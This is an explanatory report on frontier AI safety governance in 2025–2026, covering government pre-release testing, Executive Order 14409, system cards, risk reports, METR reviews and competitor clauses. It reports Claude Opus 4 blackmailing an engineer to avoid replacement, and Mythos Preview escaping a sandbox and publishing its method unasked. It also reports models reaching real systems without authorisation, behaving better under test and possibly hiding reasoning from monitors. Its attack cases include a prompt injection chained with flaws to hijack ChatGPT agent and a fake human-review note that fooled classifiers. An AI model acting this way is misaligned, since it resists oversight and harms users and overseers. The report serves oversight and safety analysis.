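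### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open weights

Access tiers and monitors work only while the developer runs the model, but removing hacking material from a model's training also affects downloaded copies. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, did this before introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, in late October 2026.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot did not set out to train a model to hack. The model's hacking ability grew with further training because the data included security material and security tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding data. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and asked for working exploits. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent.

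Moonshot removed some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which lowered its success rate from 90.5 to 81 percent, but a tool that works four times out of five is still very useful to an attacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a 33 percent success rate for the previous model, Kimi K3. Without the removal, the new training would have added 57.5 points, so Moonshot undid only about a sixth of the gain.

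Moonshot says it aims only to keep open weights from advancing the world's best hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But every time OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, Moonshot's rule allows it to publish a more dangerous one.

The removal doesn't seem to have weakened the model's coding ability much. Moonshot AI reports 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro on a coding test where GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. Outsiders can test the published weights but not the version with the full data, so they have to rely on the company's account of how much the removal reduced hacking ability. Moonshot can't withdraw the weights, and anyone who has them can try to train the missing skill back in.

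Open-weight models also limit how much time a restriction can give defenders. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that these models lagged by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports. If that lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. The institute cautioned that its estimate might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, in which case defenders would have longer.

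### Publicity, scarce computers and lost sales

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. Anthropic's launch partners included some of the world's largest technology companies. The free credits got them using the model, and they would have to pay once the credits ran out. This probably reduced the restriction's cost to Anthropic, but the danger was real. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

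Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve everyone. Mythos Preview may have been expensive to run, since the later Mythos 5.2 costs 68 percent less per token. But a company that is short of computers can raise its price until demand falls instead of turning away paying customers, and giving away up to $100 million in use would make a shortage worse.

The idea fits OpenAI poorly. The company put Astra on general sale with a monitor that itself uses a lot of computing power, and Astra's safeguards target dangerous requests rather than ones that are expensive to run.

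Neither company has published an estimate of lost revenue, so the only visible measure of the loss is the length of the delays. If a new model earns good margins for 16 weeks before rivals catch up, a three-week delay uses up nearly a fifth of that time, and a ten-week delay more than 60 percent. That would be a large loss for a leading company. Publicity could have offset part of it, but the delays are still better evidence of willingness to pay for safety than a policy document or a cheap classifier.

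A company that is ahead also loses less business by holding a model back. While no rival had a model like Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up the extra profit from selling it but risked losing few customers. By late May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close. The UK AI Security Institute found that it completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, though a newer version completed it in 6. In June Anthropic put a model of Mythos Preview's class on general sale. It may simply have finished its filters then, but the timing also fits the 2013 race model, in which a leader that can see how far behind its rivals are is only as careful as its lead allows.

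## Government testing before release

OpenAI and Anthropic let governments test their strongest models before release. CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do most of this testing. Their staff look for dangerous abilities and ways around the models' safeguards, then tell the company what they find. Neither body can stop a release, so testing reduces danger only if the company acts on the findings or the government uses them to prepare.

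### What the testers get

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that companies often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This keeps refusals from hiding what a model can do. Testers can separately attack the version with safeguards to find out how hard the dangerous abilities are to reach. The agreements also allow classified testing, presumably so that officials can use material about weapons or real attacks that they wouldn't show a company.

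In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. They measured skill in biology, hacking and software development, and compared each model with others already on the market. Of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 (45 percent) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent), a gap small enough to be partly luck. The American testers also found that known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic was still free to release the model after these tests, and it did so.

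The institutes warned that they had worked with limited time and resources. UK AISI's experts needed about seven hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse of a recent model, so a few weeks is enough time to look for jailbreaks. But it is too short for a laboratory study like the eight-week Active Site trial, so before a release governments mostly have to guess how much a model would help an attacker.

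The company receives the findings and can choose to fix a flaw, mention the test in its system card or change nothing. Specialists from other US agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Everyone else relies on what the company or the institute chooses to publish.

### Flaws that testers found in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT agent and used it to learn how the system worked. After launch, its staff tested the product by attacking it. In September, OpenAI reported that the testers had found two new security flaws, which at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. The testers then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent and made it help them bypass those protections. In certain circumstances, an attacker could take control of the computer the agent was using for that session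 and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Ordinary security reviewers might have dismissed these flaws as harmless, and testing for prompt injections alone wouldn't have found them. CAISI contributed by having specialists in both kinds of attack work together.

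UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI's testers models that didn't refuse requests, unpublished details of the safeguards, and access to the safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. The testers submitted more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, enforcing its policies differently and retraining classifiers.

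Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its biological classifiers, along with the scores the classifiers assigned to each attack. One attack got past the classifiers with a note falsely claiming that a person had reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic fixed that weakness. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response, because blocking that one method would not have stopped similar ones.

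These cases are the best evidence that government testing makes products safer, since outsiders found problems the companies had missed and the companies fixed them. But the accounts come from the companies, which had no obligation to mention flaws they didn't fix. The ChatGPT agent case also shows the limits of testing before release, because CAISI found the flaws only after the product was on sale.

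### From pledges to agreements

The White House commitments of July 2023 included outside testing before release, but did not require companies to let the government do it. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, countries and leading companies agreed that governments should have a part in testing new models. Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

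Testing continued under the Trump administration. In June 2025 the administration renamed the American institute, removing "safety" from its title, and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told the institute to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The total may also include tests of released models, since NIST describes both kinds of work together. CAISI has published detailed results for only a few of the evaluations.

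At least five competing American companies had agreed to let the government examine their models. For most of this period, participating required only staff time, some risk of a leak and perhaps a short delay. In return, the companies got free testing by skilled attackers and better relations with a government that could regulate them or buy their products. Their participation counts against the idea that rivals abandon every precaution, though it involved little sacrifice.

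### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview alarmed Washington, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) recounts. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second system of early access, this time aimed at hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text. The process has three steps:

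1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
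3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public may have to wait longer. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for 13, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the public would wait 43 days.

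A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for government review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). If a model has 16 profitable weeks before rivals catch up, a 30-day review would use up about 27 percent of that time and a 90-day review about 80 percent. A company can reduce the loss by doing its own final tests during the government's review.

The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer can refuse to take part. However, Breaking Defense (2026) argues that there is "no opting-out" of the NSA's assessment. For example, the NSA could test a model once it was on sale, even if the developer had refused early access.

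The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking wouldn't qualify as a covered model. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

### Ninety minutes to comply

The government also had other ways to stop a model. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework's text, says in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), that the government had never before used this authority to control access to a model. The department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

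By then OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the government had approved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that these two events prove the voluntary program was really an involuntary licensing system. This slightly overstates the case, because the directive didn't rely on the executive order and lasted less than three weeks. But a company deciding whether to volunteer must now consider what might happen if it refuses. Cooperation after June 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a company's concern for safety than the agreements of 2024.

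### The unpublished framework

Officials met the 1 August deadline for turning the order into a detailed framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August several large technology companies went to Washington to review the text. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it. One official said the framework was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

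Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. According to Protect Democracy's summary of their accounts, it applies to closed models with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, but defines neither condition clearly. Open-weight models are exempt. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use. Restricting employees' use could slow work at a company whose engineers rely on its newest model.

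The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Five days later, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the first 132 pages that the government had released because of the lawsuit. Officials had blacked out nearly everything except some names.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that officials had to provide, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government invoked an exemption for national security secrets, although in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. As of 6 November,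 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

Of the 30 records in the index, 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The messages run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's restricted preview of Sol, to 17 September, so officials were choosing partners before the framework existed and continued afterward. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies propose customers and officials decide which to clear.

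### Criticisms and replies

Officials have some good reasons for secrecy. If they published the hacking benchmarks, developers could train on the answers, deliberately or by accident, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra and ExploitBench. Customer lists are also commercially sensitive. But neither reason justifies withholding the procedure, the legal basis or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

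Those criteria matter because early access is valuable. If a bank gets a strong hacking model weeks before its competitors, it can fix its software first. A lawyer for Protect Democracy told Marcus that terms known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that restricted how their technology could be used. The group is a party to the lawsuit and a critic of the administration, but outsiders can't check whether its fears are justified while the rules are secret.

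Secrecy also favors large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that smaller and open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview. Open-source developers lose less from this because their models are exempt. A small company with a strong closed model loses more because it could be subject to rules that it has never read and that its bigger rivals helped revise. The White House told Axios that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

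The NSA director's role has also drawn criticism. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. The NSA has relevant expertise, since few organizations know more about breaking into well-defended computers. But it also breaks into foreign systems, which gives it an interest in getting such models early that is unrelated to public safety.

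The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies still make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The Federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost, which is a problem when the whole review may last only 30 days. The plan would do more to correct errors in classification than to reassure the public, because the assessors would still work in secret.

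Critics who want stricter testing complain that the process is voluntary and short. A company can refuse to take part, or take part and ignore the findings. NPR notes that binding rules would have to come from Congress. Supporters can reply that the leading companies have cooperated so far, and that CAISI's agreements let it continue testing after release. More time before release would help testers run slower studies, but it would also delay both products and protections, and a company might withdraw from a voluntary program in response. A compromise would keep the first review short and require companies to fix serious flaws that testers find later, but neither the executive order nor the announced CAISI agreements include that requirement.

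### Models released without a government test

Many important models reached the public without government testing. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the UK or the US had an AI safety institute. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it that March. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul safety pledge, but the company said it had kept its commitments. By July 2026, Google had given the US government early access to at least one model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini.

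Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. Neither the 2024 announcement nor the one in May 2026 names Meta as a partner, though it may have an arrangement that it hasn't made public. CAISI doesn't publish a list of its evaluations, so outsiders can't compile a full list of the models released without one.

The clearest gap concerns open-weight models. CAISI tested several DeepSeek models in September 2025, when anyone could already download them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption in the White House framework, which extends the gap to American developers. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If CAISI finds a flaw in ChatGPT agent after launch, OpenAI can repair it within a day, but a developer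 can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

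## System cards and risk reports

Government findings reach the public mainly through system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. These cards also cover the company's own tests and the model's protections. Writing one takes staff time, which a frontier company can easily spare. It becomes a significant burden only if the company delays a release to finish the card or includes results it would rather keep private.

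### Length

These are approximate page counts for the main report on one leading model a year:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60 (GPT-4) | Under 20 (Claude 2) | 60 (Gemini 1.0) |
| 2024 | 30 (GPT-4o) | 40 (Claude 3) | 150 (Gemini 1.5, later version) |
| 2025 | 60 (GPT-5) | 120 (Claude Opus 4) | 6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, first card) |

Only Anthropic's reports got longer every year, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had about 240 pages. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 was no longer than the one for GPT-4.

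Page counts are a poor measure, though. Google's first two entries are technical reports that mostly cover model performance, and the company later split its safety material between model cards and separate framework reports. OpenAI now publishes its cards as web pages, which have no fixed page count. Word counts would be fairer, since a page of charts holds much less text than a page of prose, but a paragraph copied from last year's card would still count as much as a new finding.

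### What the added pages contain

Anthropic's card for Claude 3, from March 2024, is mostly a record of scores on exams, coding problems and other measures of ability. Its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out 14 months later and is about three times as long:

| Subject | Claude 3 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Most of the card | Almost nothing |
| Dangerous abilities | A few pages | A long chapter with thresholds and scores |
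| Refusing harmful requests | Short passages | A chapter |
| Safety of agents | No separate section | A chapter, including prompt injection |
| Deception and self-preservation | No separate section | A long chapter |
| Cheating on assigned tasks | No separate section | A chapter |
| The model's own welfare | No separate section | A chapter |

Some of the new material is routine. Both 2025 models refused nearly all plainly harmful requests, and scores this close to 100 percent are little help in judging which model is safer.

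Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 also included embarrassing results. In one test, the model played an office assistant that learned from emails that a new model was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails indicated that the new model shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. The card also discloses that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4, which was not the version Anthropic eventually released.

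The biological weapons results were the most likely to change a decision, because Anthropic's safety framework tied them to the ASL-3 protections. The framework didn't set a rate of blackmail that would have stopped the release. Much of the added length therefore consists of findings that could damage the company's reputation but that no rule tied to a decision.

Anthropic continued to publish unflattering results. According to its system card for Mythos Preview, testers told an early version of the model to break out of a sandbox. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

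### Late, thin and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. The company had called the release experimental and said a card would come with general availability, though anyone could use the model in the Gemini app by the end of March. The six-page card did not mention Google DeepMind's safety framework. Google published results of its tests for dangerous abilities in a technical report that June.

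OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need one. The claim was reasonable, because OpenAI already sold more capable models, but a company that decides which of its models count as frontier also decides when it has to publish a report. In May, OpenAI published a web page with safety scores for several models, including GPT-4.1.

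xAI had no such excuse for Grok 4, which it promoted as the best model in the world when it launched it in July 2025. The card followed six weeks later. xAI has since published cards for later versions of Grok.

By publishing a system card after a model's release, a company can keep its promise to publish one without losing time to competitors. Outsiders then can't object to a test result until customers already have the model. California's SB 53 has since made this riskier by requiring developers to publish a report no later than the release of a new frontier model.

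System cards accompany releases, so a model that a company never releases may never get one, even if it writes code and runs experiments inside the company every day. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal-only model, which it called Model 2. Zvi quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

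### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of openness since 2023. Their index covers far more than safety tests. One indicator is whether a developer discloses what it pays the people who label its data.

| Edition | Developers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

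The rise in 2024 came partly from a change of method. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but developers submitted reports for the second. These reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per developer, so companies were evidently willing to publish more when asked.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that this progress has reversed, and that companies are most secretive about topics such as training data. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. But the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. The researchers added new topics and made several existing indicators harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that published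 the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

The 2025 edition also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Their addition can't account for much of the drop unless they scored extremely low. If all four had scored zero, the other nine companies would have needed to average about 58 for the overall average to be 40. The remaining explanations are the stricter indicators and a real decline, which can't be separated using the averages alone.

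The index is consistent with the growth of Anthropic's cards, because a company can write 100 more pages about how its model behaves while disclosing less about what it trained the model on. Competition gives companies a reason to publish test results but keep their methods secret, since information about training is more useful to a rival than how often a model attempts blackmail in tests.

### From test results to an overall judgment

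A risk report is a periodic report in which a company assesses the overall risk from its models. A company can list 50 test results in a system card and leave readers to judge the overall risk themselves. In a risk report, it has to reach a conclusion and defend it, which gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

Anthropic tried the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its review.

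In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Later that month, Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced these reports with regular ones covering all its deployed models.

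The second of these regular reports came out on 14 August 2026 and runs to 186 pages. It covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2. For misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developer and users would find clearly unacceptable, Anthropic builds its case from eight numbered claims. At the center is a sum with one term for each kind of misalignment:

risk = Σ (chance that it exists) × (harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop)

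The first kind is misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. The other two are kinds of misalignment it doesn't know about. One would show up across a broad range of situations, and the other only in narrow circumstances that testing might miss. Anthropic argues that at least one factor in each term is small.

Zvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. The factors also depend on each other. Suppose we estimate a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim and a 10 percent chance that monitoring would miss what it did. Multiplying these gives a 0.5 percent chance of both. But if the model is good at hiding its reasoning, both estimates are too low. If the correct figures are 20 percent and 80 percent, the result is 16 percent, 32 times as high.

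Much of the argument therefore depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning that leaves no trace in what they write. According to Zvi, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail without this one. He also objects to the list of eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, which includes planting flaws in code and copying its own weights out of the company. Showing that those eight are unlikely is reassuring only if the real danger resembles one of them.

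Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

### METR's review of the misalignment claim

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, but METR reviewed parts of it anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, sets out METR's view of the misalignment argument.

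The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its training to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

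A conclusion that risk is low because models can't yet do much damage gets weaker with every more capable model. It might still hold after the next release if it rested instead on good monitoring or reliable training.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and some of the examples the company withheld from the public led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who carefully read all 186 published pages could therefore have formed too favorable an impression without being able to tell.

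Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and in response to its comments the reviewers changed only minor wording and some of their methods, not their conclusions. Anthropic accepted some embarrassment by letting outsiders publish "far from adequate" about its main safety argument, but readers would never have learned of a review it had blocked.

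### What outside reviewers caught

METR had already found problems in earlier reports. In March 2026, it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report with access to the unredacted text. One of its concerns was that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which makes good test results less reassuring. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version as well.

METR's May 2026 review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also noted that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had left out of its argument. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the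 risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can reveal a mistake. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

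Reviews are of limited use when reviewers have little to work with. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities, and METR concluded in its June 2026 summary that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR got ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR disclosed in its September 2026 summary that Anthropic could review and edit the text before it went into the system card.

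Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR saw the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how the companies used and monitored the models. This kind of assessment covers models that never go on sale, such as Model 2. The access is also a sign of restraint, because four direct competitors showed an outsider material that they would not show each other.

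### More access and more redactions

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can still redact non-public information.

On 5 November, METR published two documents from this closer work. In a review of the August report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

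The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

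Anthropic may be making these redactions for safety, since faster rivals could make the race more dangerous, but they also protect its lead. The company still lets an outsider examine its work, but competition limits how much of it everyone else can check.

The value of the arrangement then depends heavily on METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks rules like those for financial auditors would disqualify many of the people involved. The criticisms METR has published so far suggest these ties haven't made it timid, but can't show what it would do if a harsh finding threatened its access.

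Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the company's long reports among the safety measures that have cost it commercially. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists them alongside the biology filters and the delay of Mythos. The commercial cost of the reports is harder to see than that of the other two measures, because no release appears to have waited for a risk report. Anthropic mostly gives up control over its image. Zvi was grateful that it had disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself, such as the eleven months its contractor platforms went without biological classifiers. Anthropic could easily stop disclosing such facts, because outsiders would notice a missing report but would struggle to tell if a published one left out the worst findings.

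In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to rely on auditors at all. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against settled rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI might undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could disprove. High scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that many researchers can argue over it and develop standards. That would let people check METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's, but it would give rivals the information that Anthropic redacted in November.

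## Competitor clauses and the withdrawal of Anthropic's pause commitment

Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its protections if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. Anthropic had combined such a clause with a promise to stop training or releasing models that it couldn't make safe enough, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026.

### When a rival has no protections

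Competitor clauses are based on marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what its rivals have already created. If one unprotected model is already available, a second adds little danger. But once one company drops its protections, every other company can use this argument to drop its own, so the least careful company may set the standard for all.

The leading companies' clauses differ a great deal:

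| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Advance so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Loosen its restrictions | An "extreme emergency" in which AI would help with defense |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections | Lower its required protections | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
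| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Not adopt some protections itself | No comparable conditions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk model without comparable protections | Adjust its own protections | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |

Anthropic's first clause applied to a near-apocalypse, while its second covered an ordinary commercial situation. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, that the second clause was in a footnote. That clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, though few readers took them that way.

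OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the tightest conditions for lowering protections in response to a competitor. If OpenAI's protections rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released a similar model with protections rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 but not to 3, and only if it judged that this added no meaningful risk. Requiring OpenAI to stay above its rival prevents companies from undercutting each other step by step, but one careless release by a rival could still lead OpenAI to halve its protections.

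None of the three companies is known to have used its clause. OpenAI would have to announce that it had done so, but Google DeepMind wouldn't, so outsiders might never learn that it had skipped a protection because of a rival. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others press ahead, had not yet arisen. Rivals had already released capable open-weight models with weak protections, so a company that wanted an excuse to use its clause could probably have found one.

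### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, if its safety measures fell behind. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment" not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, no longer contains the pause commitment. The company argued that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused and others didn't, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

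The gap between the two lists is widest for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that even the most capable states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing it. The developer should also restrict its own insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for such models is less definite. It includes ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, which AI would search for problems, and better testing of its models and safeguards. The company wrote that it couldn't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

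Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also added regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that are "not hard commitments". If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead with a model, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how its protections compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

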